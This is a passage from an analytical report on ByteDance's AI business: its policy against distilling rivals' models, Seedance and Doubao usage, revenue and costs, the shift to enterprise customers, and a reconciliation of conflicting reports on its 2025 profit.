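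Zhu's second reason is the better of the two, but it doesn't rule out distillation. ByteDance could keep one version of a model free of rivals' data for research and release another trained on that data. This would take extra compute and staff time, though far less than a second pre-training run. The prospect that rivals' reasoning may become less readable could even be a reason to distil now, while some of it is still visible. Zhang's limit applies most clearly to a company that only copies, because a student model can surpass its teacher if it is then trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

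ByteDance's complicated history with the US government over TikTok may also have contributed to the ban. People close to the company gave it as one reason, The Information reported on 5 August. Anthropic had accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu of extracting Claude's output, but not ByteDance. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or trade blacklists. ByteDance still runs a large business in the United States and had more to lose there than most of its Chinese rivals.

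Luo's sources said that TikTok had "almost zero" weight in the decision. On 6 August, Liang dismissed talk of external pressure as guesswork. He was probably responding to The Information's article, although 每经网 quotes him without naming the article.

The early date of the rule only partly supports Liang. ByteDance made it before distillation became a diplomatic dispute, but the US government had been threatening TikTok since 2020, and OpenAI's terms gave ByteDance a legal reason to be careful. The ban on open-weight models is better evidence. ByteDance could have trained on a Chinese model such as K3 without breaking into anyone's service, so fear of Washington explains this ban less well. Still, a White House official had accused Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's model to train K3, and ByteDance might have wanted to avoid that dispute.

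Zhang probably believed in the technical case and found the decision easier because of the risk in America. This is an inference, since every account of the internal debate comes from unnamed people or from executives defending the policy. The Information also called TikTok only "one reason", so Liang's reason could be another.

Zhu said ByteDance was not fully confident of reaching the world's top level and could face serious consequences if it fell behind. Yicai Global reports that Seed's managers accept the policy's risk because they think artificial general intelligence is still at an early stage.

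### Why video led and language lagged

陈 and 高 attribute Seedance's success to the decision to scale up pre-training when others did not. The timing fits this explanation, but the cause is an inference, because ByteDance also changed the model's design and spent almost a year refining it, and it has not published a test that separates these effects.

They also point out that video is a smaller problem than language. Seedance's core algorithm team had just over ten people, and a video model demands less of inference chips. A leading language model needs far more varied data and close cooperation between many departments. ByteDance reportedly trained Seedance 2.0 on large numbers of Nvidia's weakened H20 chips, so export controls may have hurt its video work less. This explanation has the most reported evidence.

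Competition in video was probably weaker as well. OpenAI was retreating from video when Seedance 2.0 came out, while in language ByteDance faced full competition from both OpenAI and Anthropic. This is also an inference, but Seedance fell from first to sixth as Google and Kuaishou released new models, which supports it.

Douyin's enormous supply of videos may have helped Seedance, but this is a guess. Google, which owns YouTube, and Kuaishou, which has its own video app, both now rank above ByteDance on Arena. But MiniMax has no comparable video platform and is level with Seedance on Artificial Analysis. It is also unclear how much of Douyin's material ByteDance used.

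The late start and the neglect of coding explain much about ByteDance's position in language models. 陈 and 高 write that China's large technology companies recognised only in early 2026 that they had missed the opportunity in coding. By then many programmers were using Anthropic's models, and their successes and failures gave the company material for improving the next ones. Doubao had far more users than most Chinese assistants, but requests for recipes, for example, do little to help a model learn to fix software. Zhu's remark that the American labs have more valuable user data fits this account, though he did not compare that data with Doubao's.

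ByteDance has since tried to correct the problem. Zhang personally recruited Guo Daya, a core researcher at DeepSeek, to lead training for coding. Zhang also said bringing Volcano Engine, Feishu and Doubao together would give ByteDance an advantage in compute and data. But he warned Seed not to organize all its work around coding, because he expected larger opportunities elsewhere.

ByteDance's refusal to distil could explain part of its gap with Chinese rivals, if they did distil as Anthropic alleges, but it cannot explain the gap with Anthropic. A shortage of advanced chips may help explain why ByteDance trails the American labs, but Moonshot built a better language model under the same export controls, with less money and compute.

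## From models to products and revenue

The second half of Liang's formula is that intelligence will improve creativity and experience. Most users of ByteDance's models use them for free through the Doubao assistant, while most of the revenue comes from companies. In July 2026 ByteDance created a department called the Creativity Service Platform to sell cloud services and software to businesses. *字节跳动To B战略升级* (杨, 2026) reports that the name comes from the formula.

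### Users and tokens

The research firm QuestMobile counted 382 million monthly users of Doubao in June 2026. In March it had counted 345 million, compared with 166 million for Alibaba's Qwen and 127 million for DeepSeek, according to DoNews' *2亿人用不活一个豆包* (2026). A monthly user is anyone who opens the app at least once in the month, so someone who used Doubao once counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

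Daily users are a better sign of habit than monthly users. AFP put Doubao's daily users at more than 100 million in February. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026), they had passed 200 million by September, roughly half of the app's monthly users.

Token use has grown much faster. Doubao models reached 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, about 1,500 times the 120 billion in May 2024 (李, 2026, *火山引擎发布豆包大模型2.1 Pro 豆包日均Token使用量已突破180万亿、两年增长1500倍*). This total combines ByteDance's internal use, outside customers and the Doubao app, according to *豆包40亿美金ARR，照样得面临终极叙事* (虎嗅网, 2026). No newer total has appeared.

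Tokens measure how much work the models do, which can rise without any new users. An agent fixing software for an afternoon may use millions of them. In November Tencent said its office assistant WorkBuddy used more than 100 trillion tokens a day with just over 10 million daily users, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge*. That is about 10 million tokens per user. Even if all 180 trillion of ByteDance's tokens had gone to Doubao's 200 million daily users, each would have used only 900,000.

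### What Doubao earns and what it costs

The Doubao app took in less than 1 million yuan a day in the first half of 2026, mostly from shopping commissions, according to *字节豆包日收入不足百万，Seedance毛利率达70%* (高 and 陈, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet LatePost. People bought about 10 million yuan of goods a day through Doubao. Purchases through Douyin averaged 9.6 billion yuan a day in 2024, nearly a thousand times as much.

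高 and 陈 think the problem is that most people shop for pleasure. People who enjoy browsing gain little from an assistant that does it for them. Booking a taxi suits an assistant better, since few people enjoy comparing fares. In June, ByteDance was testing ride-hailing in Doubao in Beijing and Hangzhou with the operator Cao Cao. But DoNews reported that a reporter who tried it found the same trip more expensive than in Cao Cao's own app, possibly because the coupons did not carry over. Liang wants the assistant to connect existing services, but users have little reason to book through it if they pay more.

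The cost figures are estimates. 高 and 陈 started from Volcano Engine's public prices, adjusted for its profit margin and users' habits, and concluded that the app was using tens of millions of yuan of compute a day by May. Text chat costs a few hundredths of a yuan per person per day. Reasoning, image recognition, and voice or video calls cost several to dozens of times as much.

A small group of heavy users can therefore account for most of the cost. Suppose 180 million people cost 0.05 yuan each per day, and another 20 million, who talk to Doubao over video, cost 1 yuan each. The first group costs 9 million yuan a day and the second costs 20 million.

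Other estimates vary widely. The data firm Xsignal puts the inference cost of Doubao's tokens at about 8 billion yuan a year, or 22 million a day, while a calculation based on token volumes gives more than 30 billion a year, according to DoNews. The broker Guolian Minsheng Securities estimated ByteDance's combined costs, including free use of Doubao, at 132 million to 240 million yuan a day, Huxiu reports. The highest figures probably include work for paying customers, so they overstate the loss on the app.

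DoNews argues that ByteDance's cash flow could not sustain this for long, which seems exaggerated. 高 and 陈 write that Seedance's reported revenue of more than 1 billion yuan a month roughly covers Doubao's compute costs. Costs of that size would total about $900 million over six months, while The Information reported a net profit of $20 billion for the first half of 2026. ByteDance can afford Doubao at its present size, though the costs grow with use.

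On 24 June ByteDance began charging for some of Doubao's functions. The paid tiers cost 68, 200 and 500 yuan a month, and the most expensive annual plan costs 5,088 yuan. Basic functions stay free, while subscribers pay for those that need more compute, such as office tasks and an "expert mode".

To cover 1 billion yuan a month, ByteDance would need about 15 million subscribers at 68 yuan, or 4% of Doubao's monthly users. The true number is higher, because subscribers use more compute than other users. Chinese consumers are also used to getting such services free. Baidu began charging 59.9 yuan a month for its Ernie assistant in November 2023, then dropped the fee in April 2025 and refunded its customers.

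### Six cents per million tokens

ByteDance's whole model business had annualised revenue of $4 billion in July 2026, according to 财新网's *字节跳动调整AI业务架构 大模型业务ARR为40亿美元* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *ByteDance tops China’s AI revenue at $4bn, folds Lark into Doubao*, calls it the most that any Chinese company has disclosed for AI. The figure projects July's average rate over a full year, so ByteDance took in roughly $333 million that month.

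A month is the shortest reasonable period to use for such a calculation, and a quarter gives a steadier figure, according to an analysis by Yicai. Tencent extrapolated its figure for WorkBuddy, more than $500 million, from seven days of data.

The revenue can be spread over the tokens:

$4 billion ÷ 365 days = about $11 million a day

$11 million ÷ 180 trillion tokens = about 6 cents per million tokens

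Six cents is 0.41 yuan at 6.8 yuan to the dollar. ByteDance's list price for its main model, Doubao 2.1 Pro, is far higher, at 6 yuan per million tokens the model reads and 30 yuan per million it writes, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026).

Part of the difference comes from caching. An agent reads the same files and instructions repeatedly, and the server can store its earlier work on them, so ByteDance charges only 1.2 yuan per million repeated tokens. If 94% of an agent's tokens are repeated, 4% are new and 2% are output, the average price is 1.97 yuan per million. This is close to the 1.96 yuan that ByteDance gives as its combined price for coding and agents, according to 张 in *Token调用量增长超10倍！豆包大模型2.1上线，Seedance 2.5预计7月初正式上线*.

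That is still nearly five times 0.41 yuan. The main reason for the remaining gap is that many of the 180 trillion tokens bring in no revenue, because they answer free users' questions or serve ByteDance's own staff and apps. The average price of the tokens customers do pay for depends on their share of the total:

| Share of tokens that customers pay for | Paid tokens a day | Average price per million |
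|---|---|---|
| 100% | 180 trillion | $0.06 (0.41 yuan) |
| 15% | 27 trillion | $0.41 (2.8 yuan) |
| 5% | 9 trillion | $1.22 (8.3 yuan) |
| 1% | 1.8 trillion | $6.09 (41 yuan) |

The best evidence of outside customers' real share is from 2025. Companies used 1,944 trillion tokens on Chinese public clouds that year, and Volcano Engine supplied 49.5% of them, or about 2.6 trillion a day. Total use of Doubao models was no more than 18 trillion tokens a day in June 2025. Outside customers therefore accounted for roughly 15%, and perhaps less, since the total rose steeply later in the year. Their share may have changed since, and the price calculation combines July's revenue with June's tokens, but the price they pay is clearly several times 6 cents.

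虎嗅网 infers that consumers bring in less than a tenth of the $4 billion. This is plausible, because a tenth would be about 7.5 million yuan a day, more than seven times what the Doubao app earned before it had subscriptions. Smaller Chinese companies also sell mainly to businesses and programmers. Zhipu had annualised revenue of about $1 billion, none of it from consumer products. DeepSeek had $400 million to $500 million, and Moonshot had just over $300 million.

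ByteDance comfortably leads its domestic rivals in AI revenue, but the sum is only about 2% of the company's 2025 revenue and less than 6% of the $70 billion it considered spending on infrastructure in 2026. A November estimate still put ByteDance at $4 billion and six Chinese companies at $11 billion combined, against $105 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Leads Six Chinese AI Firms in $11 Billion Annual Revenue Estimate* (2026).

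### Seedance and the people who make short dramas

Much of the money seems to come from video. 高 and 陈 reported in June that Seedance had annualised revenue of $2 billion, nearly all from companies. A week later, Tan Dai of Volcano Engine said that every Seedance revenue figure in circulation was too high but did not give the correct one, according to 财联社's *火山引擎总裁澄清Seedance收入传闻* (2026). The $2 billion is therefore best read as an upper limit, and Seedance may account for less than half of the July total.

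Seedance's best-known customers make short dramas, which viewers watch on their phones in episodes of a minute or two. 高 and 陈 describe how a production company uses Seedance. Software breaks the script into shots and writes a prompt for each. The company uploads pictures of the characters and settings it has already approved, and Seedance generates the clips. Most of the human work is then checking the clips and picking out usable footage.

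A leading maker of animated dramas spends about 50,000 yuan on compute, presumably per series. In March, Seedance 2.0 cost 46 yuan per million tokens, or about 1 yuan per second of video, according to DoNews. At that price, 50,000 yuan would pay for nearly 14 hours of video. If a series runs for two hours, the company can generate about seven seconds for every second it uses. Being able to try a shot several ways cheaply helps creative work, but it does not show that the finished dramas are better.

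Dramas account for 55% of token use and bring ByteDance more than 1 billion yuan a month, according to a June report by The Paper. The 55% is probably a share of a much smaller total than 180 trillion tokens a day, such as the tokens used by paying customers. At the list price of 46 yuan per million tokens, 55% of 180 trillion would cost drama makers more than 4 billion yuan a day, while 1 billion yuan a month buys about 0.7 trillion tokens a day. The 55% could apply to the full 180 trillion only if drama makers paid far less than the list price.

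Tan says short dramas and film are only a tiny part of Seedance's use. He lists advertising in several languages, industrial training videos and simulated scenes for training robots and self-driving cars. He may mean that dramas are one use among many, even if they make up most of the volume. But his statement is the only evidence for the wider market, and 高 and 陈 wrote that revenue growth had slowed and that Seedance was still unproven beyond dramas.

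At the August staff meeting, Tan said that companies use Seedance far more on weekdays than at weekends, 钛媒体 reported. If so, people mainly use it for work. He also said that video generation had been "more of a toy" before Seedance 2.0. The user base of Jimeng, ByteDance's own app for making AI video, supports his account. ByteDance wants the public to watch and share videos there, but the app peaked at around 2.5 million daily users, most of them professionals.

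高 and 陈 put Seedance's gross margin at 70%, so servers and inference cost about 3 yuan for every 10 yuan in sales. The margin depends on how long ByteDance expects its chips to last. If the 3 yuan were all depreciation over five years, assuming a three-year life instead would raise the cost to 5 yuan and cut the margin to 50%.

### The turn to business customers

ByteDance moved towards business customers during the spring and summer of 2026. According to 高 and 陈, a senior ByteDance executive visited Anthropic around April, and soon afterwards ByteDance began shifting AI resources from consumer products to business products. Its leaders told the model-as-a-service business to increase revenue tenfold and expand faster abroad. On 30 July ByteDance combined the teams that build Feishu and Doubao.

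Anthropic was an obvious example for ByteDance to follow, because one programmer whose employer pays can bring in more revenue than hundreds of casual users. About 30 million people used Anthropic's products each day, far fewer than used Doubao, but its coding tool Claude Code had reached annualised revenue of $2.5 billion by February, nine months after its launch.

Liang gave different reasons. In August he said that AI's unexpectedly fast progress at work had made business customers more important. More than 90% of Feishu's new customers in the second quarter had also bought its AI products. In September, according to Yicai, he added that working together is one of a company's most basic needs and that every major technological shift has changed the tools people use to do it.

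His reasons are sound but incomplete. The 90% is weaker evidence than it looks, since it leaves out existing customers and doesn't show how much the new ones spent or whether their staff used what they had bought. A financial motive explains the timing at least as well, because by June ByteDance had a free assistant that earned almost nothing and a video model that companies were paying for.

The change is also less sudden than it appears. Tan told Jiemian, a Chinese business news site, that Volcano Engine had made selling model access its most important business three years earlier, when many in the industry thought it would lose money. *豆包2.1杀到生产现场* (纪, 2026) reports that Volcano Engine had more than 1.1 million companies and individual developers as customers by June 2026. More than 200 companies were each using over 1 trillion tokens a year, twice as many as at the end of 2025.

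Chinese carmakers and others spent 710 million yuan on AI for car cockpits in the first half of 2026, and Volcano Engine had 45% of that market, according to Gasgoo's *ByteDance Adds New Revenue Stream! Volcano Engine Tops AI Cockpit Rankings* (2026). That share comes to about 1.8 million yuan a day, nearly double the most that the Doubao app was earning early on.

The main product of this shift is Doubao Work, an agent for office tasks that works closely with Feishu. It came out on 25 August, as Chinese internet companies moved towards office AI after spending billions of yuan to attract consumers, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance Launches Doubao Work as China’s Tech Giants Pivot to Office AI*. ByteDance said that by 18 November, Doubao Work had more than 8 million daily users and annual recurring revenue of over 2 billion yuan ($300 million) from companies.

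Doubao Work has started fast. It earns at least five times as much a day from companies as the main app earned in early 2026, with a twenty-fifth of the users. Tencent's WorkBuddy still had more users and revenue, although the two companies calculate revenue differently.

*豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (李, 2026) reports that since 12 November Doubao Work has offered Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and a DeepSeek model alongside ByteDance's own. Customers can now choose the best model for a task, but the change also suggests that ByteDance's own models were not enough to win every customer. The company can succeed as a seller of office software while its language models trail, but its revenue would then be weaker evidence of the intelligence it has obtained from its own computation.

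ByteDance is still developing products for consumers. On 24 November it opened an invitation-only test of Xiaodou, a personal assistant separate from Doubao, according to TechNode's *ByteDance opens invitation-only beta for Xiaodou personal AI assistant* (2026).

### Do consumers and businesses improve the same model?

Liang reasonably claimed in January that well-rounded models need both consumer and business users. Consumers ask about almost anything, in dialect, with blurred photos and unfinished sentences, so they expose weaknesses that a test with clean inputs would miss. Businesses give models long tasks with results that someone can check.

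But the evidence for this feedback is weak. ByteDance fell behind in coding even though Doubao was popular. It then expanded the team that reviews its training data from about 1,500 people to more than 3,000 to prepare material for coding models. If ordinary use of Doubao had supplied that material, ByteDance would have had less need to expand the team.

Its rivals are counterexamples too. Zhipu earned nothing from consumer products and Moonshot made more than 70% of its revenue from selling model access, yet both had better coding models than ByteDance. A company can evidently build a strong coding model without hundreds of millions of consumers, though Liang could reply that such a model is not well-rounded.

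ByteDance reports better results on tasks where consumer use might help. It says Doubao 2.1 Pro leads the world at operating mobile phones and understanding images, and Doubao's users often send it pictures. This fits Liang's claim, but ByteDance also has long experience with video and may simply have trained the model more on these tasks.

Business customers may also limit what ByteDance can learn from them. The enterprise version of Doubao that it tested in July keeps each company's data separate, and a bank that pays for this is unlikely to let ByteDance train on its contracts. ByteDance can still learn which kinds of task fail and which features people stop using. It could test Liang's claim properly by training one model with data from business use and one without, then comparing them on ordinary consumers' questions, but it has published no such test.

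### What changes at work and at home

Rocky Lee, an online seller from Xi'an, gave the most concrete account of office work when he spoke to AFP in February. He used Doubao and other AI tools to choose products, research markets and write sales scripts. He estimated that his team, which once had more than a dozen people, now needed only four or five. That would be a large reduction in staff, but the figure is his estimate alone, and the reduction cannot be credited solely to Doubao.

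In April, ByteDance released a voice model that can listen while it speaks, so that it interrupts people less often by mistake. The company said that, by its own measurement, satisfaction with calls to Doubao, its assistant in China, rose by 8.34%. The growth in daily users also suggests that people find Doubao useful, although it could also be because the app is free or because Douyin sends people to it.

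Most other evidence about work comes from ByteDance's tests of its models. The company says Doubao 2.1 Pro got the highest score on GDPval, an OpenAI test based on real tasks from 44 occupations, and that more than 60% of developers in a trial preferred its code to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6's. These results are some evidence of how well the model can do office tasks, but they do not measure how much time an office saves after accounting for the time its staff spend writing instructions and correcting mistakes.

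ByteDance's most striking example is from chip design. Doubao 2.1 Pro worked for nearly 18 hours, went through nine rounds of revision and wrote 1,303 lines of code describing a circuit. The circuit then passed a test of recognising handwritten digits. An engineer would not need to be present for most of that time, but ByteDance did not report how long people spent preparing the task or how long an engineer would have needed to do it alone.

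## The 2025 profit figures and what explains them

On 20 April 2026, several Chinese news outlets reported that ByteDance's net profit had fallen by more than 70% in 2025 and blamed spending on AI. An executive disputed the explanation within a day, and other reports said profit rose that year. Which account is right affects how risky the strategy looks, because a company that had already given up most of its profit to buy compute would have much less room for mistakes than one whose profit was still growing.

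### The conflicting reports

Bloomberg published the first and highest estimate, $50 billion, on 19 December 2025. *TikTok Owner ByteDance on Track for $50 Billion Profit in 2025* (2025) cited people who said the company had made about $40 billion in the first three quarters and had already passed its internal target for the year.

Four months later, *ByteDance’s Annual Profit Tumbles Over 70% on TikTok Owner's AI Investment* (Lv, 2026) cited a single source for the fall. The source said ByteDance had sharply increased its spending on computing power, infrastructure and research in the second half of 2025. Lv calculated that net profit fell from $33 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

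Caixin's *ByteDance's Profit Plunges 70% on Aggressive AI Spending* (2026) and Yang's *ByteDance profit drops over 70% as AI spending surges* give much the same account, as does the Securities Times report relayed in CnTechPost's *ByteDance 2025 profit plunges over 70% as AI spending surges*. All three report that revenue grew by about 20% in China and nearly 50% abroad. The figures match so closely that the reports may share a single source, so they only weakly confirm each other.

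Li Liang, a vice-president at Douyin Group, replied in a post that the drop came mainly from changes in preferred stock and option costs, which did not reflect the company's operations, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 21)* (2026). Without them, he said, revenue and profit had both grown. He conceded that the operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue) had dipped slightly in the second half, which he attributed to slower growth in domestic e-commerce and more investment in new businesses.

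In The Standard's version of the post, Li lists investment in emerging businesses as a cause of the fall in net profit, alongside preferred stock and options. This makes it more plausible that AI spending contributed. Li had an interest in making the company look healthy, and neither version gives any amounts. But he did not deny the 70% figure, which he said followed International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), the accounting rules that companies use in many countries.

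The later reports support him. On 27 May Bloomberg still put ByteDance's 2025 profit at roughly $50 billion. In September three sources told The Information that the profit was $42 billion, 27% more than in 2024, according to IT之家's *因AI投入加大，消息称字节跳动今年上半年利润降至200亿美元* (2026).

| Source | Date | Profit for 2025 | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | 19 December 2025 | About $50 billion expected | "Profits" and "net income", not defined |
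| Lv | 20 April 2026 | Down more than 70%, to about $9 billion by Lv's calculation | Net profit, under IFRS according to Li |
| Li Liang, in Caixin | By 21 April 2026 | Higher than in 2024, no figure | Profit without preferred-stock changes and option costs |
| Bloomberg | 27 May 2026 | About $50 billion | "Profit", not defined |
| The Information, in IT之家 | 15 September 2026 | $42 billion, up 27% | Net profit, not defined |

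Li's reply can reconcile the April figure with The Information's. Reported net profit follows the accounting rules, while adjusted net profit leaves out items such as changes in the value of preferred shares and the cost of staff options. ByteDance's reported profit could therefore have fallen by 70% in the same year that its adjusted profit rose by 27%.

Lv's $9 billion figure is less certain than the 70% fall it is based on. The Information's figures also imply a 2024 profit of $33 billion, so the $33 billion may be adjusted rather than reported profit. If reported profit in 2024 was only $20 billion, for example, a 70% fall would leave $6 billion.

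The $42 billion and the $50 billion are harder to reconcile. The Information reported that profit in the first half of 2026 was $20 billion, a single-digit percentage lower than a year earlier, which implies a profit of $20 billion to $22 billion in the first half of 2025. If ByteDance had made $40 billion by the end of September, as Bloomberg's sources said, it would have earned nearly as much in the third quarter as in the whole first half. The two outlets probably used different definitions of profit (perhaps only one deducted option costs), or one set of sources was wrong.

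### How a higher valuation produces a loss

Investors in a private company usually receive preferred shares. These carry rights that ordinary shares lack, such as the right to convert them into ordinary shares or, in some circumstances, to make the company buy them back. Because the company might have to buy them back, they may count as a liability under IFRS.

A company revalues this kind of liability every time it prepares accounts. If the company has become more valuable, so have the preferred shares, and on paper it owes their holders more. The increase counts as a loss, although no cash has left the company.

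Suppose a firm earns an operating profit of 50 every year, and investors hold preferred shares equal to 30% of the firm. In a year when the firm's value rises by 100, their shares gain 30, which the firm records as a loss. Ignoring tax, its reported profit that year is 20.

| Change in the firm's value | Operating profit | Gain or loss on preferred shares | Reported profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
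| Up 100 | 50 | −30 | 20 |
| Up 120 | 50 | −36 | 14 |
| Down 100 | 50 | +30 | 80 |

A firm whose value is steady one year and rises by 120 the next would report a 72% fall in profit, even though its business did equally well in both years.

This has happened to ByteDance before. Its net loss grew by more than 87% in 2021, to $84.9 billion, largely because of how it accounted for convertible securities (Fox Business' *TikTok parent ByteDance sees losses swell in push for growth*). Changes in the market value of those securities came to $75.6 billion, compared with $14.6 billion for research and development (ETCentric's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Sees Losses Rise but Shows Profit*). Without those changes, the loss would have been about $9 billion.

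Pandaily's *ByteDance Did Not Lose $84.9B in 2021 as Claimed* relays an example LatePost used to explain the 2021 loss. If investors buy in when a company is worth $10 billion and its value rises to $50 billion, they gain $40 billion on paper and the company records a $40 billion loss. This assumes the investors own the whole company. If they owned 30%, the loss would be $12 billion. When a company lists on a stock exchange, its preferred shares normally convert into ordinary ones, the liability disappears and these losses stop. Kuaishou and Meituan, another Chinese internet company, reported large losses for similar reasons before they listed.

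People have mistaken such changes for business results before. ByteDance's net loss shrank from $29.1 billion in the first quarter of 2021 to $4.7 billion a year later, and ETCentric attributes this to new cost cutting. But the $24.4 billion improvement was larger than the quarter's revenue of $18.3 billion, so cost cutting could not have achieved it. A smaller rise in the company's valuation probably explains most of it.

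Under the same rules, a falling valuation would raise reported profit. In December 2023 ByteDance offered to buy shares from investors at a price that valued the company at $268 billion, about 10% less than a year earlier, according to The Star's *TikTok owner ByteDance offers to buy back US$5 billion* (2023).

A stock option lets an employee buy shares later at a fixed price. Accountants estimate the option's value and deduct that value from profit over the years the employee must stay to earn it. If the company has to settle an award in cash, the deduction rises with the company's valuation.

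Li's measure is common in the industry. Kuaishou, for example, left out both share-based pay and changes in the value of its preferred shares when it calculated its adjusted loss for 2021. But the two items should be treated differently, because revaluing preferred shares costs the business nothing, while options are pay for work, and ByteDance spends cash buying shares back from its staff. It also uses share-like awards to attract and keep language-model researchers, as CnTechPost notes, so part of the option cost is a cost of AI. Li's reply would have been more useful if it had given the two amounts separately.

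### Was the effect large enough in 2025?

If ByteDance's adjusted profit was $42 billion and its reported profit about $9 billion, preferred shares and options have to account for the gap of about $33 billion. Estimating the preferred shares' part of that gap requires knowing how much of the company they represent and how much ByteDance's value rose during 2025. Global institutions owned 58% of the company in 2024, though some of their holdings may be ordinary shares.

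That rise depends on which valuation the accountants used. A share buyback in late 2024 valued ByteDance at about $300 billion, and another in August 2025 valued it at more than $330 billion. In November 2025 a Bank of China investment company auctioned a small stake, priced at a valuation of $360 billion. The venture firm Capital Today beat up to six other bidders at a valuation of $480 billion, according to The Edge Singapore. Yet The Information reported after TikTok's American deal in January 2026 that private trades still valued the company at about $330 billion.

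| Value at the end of 2025 | Rise from $300 billion | Loss if preferred shares are 29% of the company | Loss if they are 58% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $330 billion | $30 billion | $9 billion | $17 billion |
| $360 billion | $60 billion | $17 billion | $35 billion |
| $480 billion | $180 billion | $52 billion | $104 billion |

The range is too wide to prove Li right, but it shows that preferred shares could have caused the whole gap without an extreme assumption. Option costs would also account for part of it.

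The 2026 figures also suggest that the $42 billion profit The Information reported for 2025 is an adjusted figure. Investors valued ByteDance at around $550 billion in February and $600 billion in April, according to Augment's *A major private-market liquidity story without an IPO*. If the company's value rose from $480 billion to $600 billion and preferred shares made up 29% of it, the rise in those shares' value would create a $35 billion accounting loss, enough to eliminate the first half's profit. The Information still reported a $20 billion profit, so its figures almost certainly exclude such losses.

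### Could AI spending have caused the fall?

A 70% fall from $33 billion is a drop of about $23 billion in profit. ByteDance's revenue also grew by about $45 billion in 2025, which would have added more than $9 billion to profit at the 2024 margin of 21%. To explain the drop, AI costs would therefore have had to rise by about $33 billion from 2024.

ByteDance reportedly spent about $21 billion on capital projects in 2025. Even deducting all of it from that year's profit would not explain the fall in profit, and depreciation spreads the cost over several years. If a company buys chips evenly through the year, it has owned them for an average of six months by year-end. If it writes them off over five years, that year's depreciation is half of a fifth of the price, or $2.1 billion on $21 billion.

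Depreciation on chips bought in 2024 also rose in 2025, because ByteDance used them for the full year instead of half a year. If it spent about $11 billion on them, this adds $1.1 billion. The total increase in depreciation is about $3.2 billion, or a seventh of the $23 billion.

According to the April reports, spending rose most in the second half of 2025, which makes depreciation a weaker explanation. If ByteDance bought chips evenly between July and December and depreciated them over five years, the 2025 charge would be only about a twentieth of their price. A three-year life would strengthen the AI explanation somewhat, because the first year's charge on $21 billion would then be $3.5 billion.

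Some AI costs reduce profit immediately, including researchers' pay, electricity and rented compute. ByteDance was spending billions of dollars on overseas leases by the end of 2025. If its bill for rented compute rose by $5 billion and its pay for AI staff by $2 billion, AI would have reduced profit by about $10 billion, including depreciation. That is less than half of the reported $23 billion fall. For AI to explain the whole fall, immediate costs would have had to rise by nearly $20 billion in one year on top of depreciation, which is more than ByteDance spent on all research and development in 2021.

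If ByteDance had made $40 billion by the end of September, it would have needed to lose about $31 billion in the last three months to finish the year with $9 billion. AI spending could hardly explain a loss that size, which is more than the whole year's capital budget. A revaluation of preferred shares could easily explain it, and the auction at $480 billion took place in that quarter.

AI therefore probably reduced ByteDance's 2025 profit by several billion dollars, and the accounting items explain most of the reported collapse. The exact split between the two is unknown.

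### How Liang's speech became part of the story

People sometimes take Liang's January speech as a justification for the fall in profit, apparently because of Lv's article of 20 April. Lv describes the fall and then reports that Liang told a company-wide meeting at the beginning of the year that AI was a larger core opportunity than personal computers and the web. Lv does not write that Liang was defending the 2025 results, but the order of the paragraphs could easily give that impression.

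The article also makes Liang's claim stronger than it is in Sun's account of the speech, where Liang said AI was "at least on par" with the earlier eras. The closest Lv's article comes to a justification is the unnamed source's statement that investment in computing power is "an important ticket to the endgame of AI". Yang and CnTechPost gave the same account of profit and AI spending without mentioning the speech.

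Liang spoke almost three months before the fall in profit became news, and none of the published reports of his speech mentions profit. The latest public figure at the time was Bloomberg's $50 billion, which would have been a record. He may have known that the financial statements would show a large loss on preferred shares, but he would not have needed an argument about AI to defend it.

When ByteDance's leaders have talked about short-term sacrifice, they have mostly meant rankings, and a company could accept a lower ranking while its profit rose. In August Liang told staff that the company was prepared to give up its short-term standing in the race to build AI models in exchange for a stronger technical foundation, Caixin reported. Zhang Yiming had made a similar argument when he ruled out distillation.

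According to Yang, ByteDance told shareholders that it would increase technology investment again in 2026 and face higher compliance costs abroad, which Yang took to mean continued pressure on margins. This was the closest ByteDance came to warning them about profit. Shareholders could reasonably have expected profit to grow more slowly than revenue, or even fall a little, but the statement was about 2026 and gave no reason to expect a collapse.

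### The pressure that did arrive

The figures for the first half of 2026 are better evidence of strain. Revenue rose about 30%, to $120 billion, but net profit fell to $20 billion. The Information's three sources attributed the decline to AI investment. 凤凰网's *因加大AI投入，字节跳动2026上半年净利润下降* (2026) gives ByteDance's net margin as 26% in 2023, 21% in 2024 and about 16.7% in the first half of 2026.

The Information's figures for 2025, a profit of $42 billion on revenue of about $200 billion, also give a margin of 21%. By this measure, the margin did not fall in 2025, the year of the supposed collapse. It fell five points in 2024, when ByteDance's capital spending was roughly half its 2025 level.

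The annual figure hides a change during the year, though. The growth rates make it possible to estimate each half separately:

| Period | Revenue | Net profit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $92 billion | $20–22 billion | 22–24% |
| Second half of 2025 | $108 billion | $20–22 billion | 19–20% |
| First half of 2026 | $120 billion | $20 billion | 16.7% |

The April reports were therefore right that profitability weakened in the second half of 2025, as Li admitted, but wrong about how much if The Information's figures are correct. ByteDance made about the same profit in each of these three periods while its sales grew by 30%.

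If ByteDance had kept its profit margin from early 2025, it would have earned $26 billion to $29 billion in the first half of 2026, $6 billion to $9 billion more than it did. Depreciation explains part of the difference, but it would have risen by only about $3 billion from a year earlier even if ByteDance was already buying equipment at a rate of $70 billion a year. Rented compute, AI salaries and the cost of offering Doubao for free could account for much of the rest.

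Other businesses probably contributed too. 虎嗅网 estimates that the value of goods sold through ByteDance's e-commerce in China grew by about 15% in the first half of 2026, after nearly 30% in 2025. Growth in local services slowed from 50% to around 30%, and ByteDance lowered its full-year targets for both. Advertising and e-commerce help pay for AI, so slower growth there makes the same AI budget harder to fund.

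AI is still the most likely main cause, because ByteDance increased its spending most there. But without accounts for each business, nobody outside the company can separate the cost of AI from other costs, such as expanding TikTok's shops.

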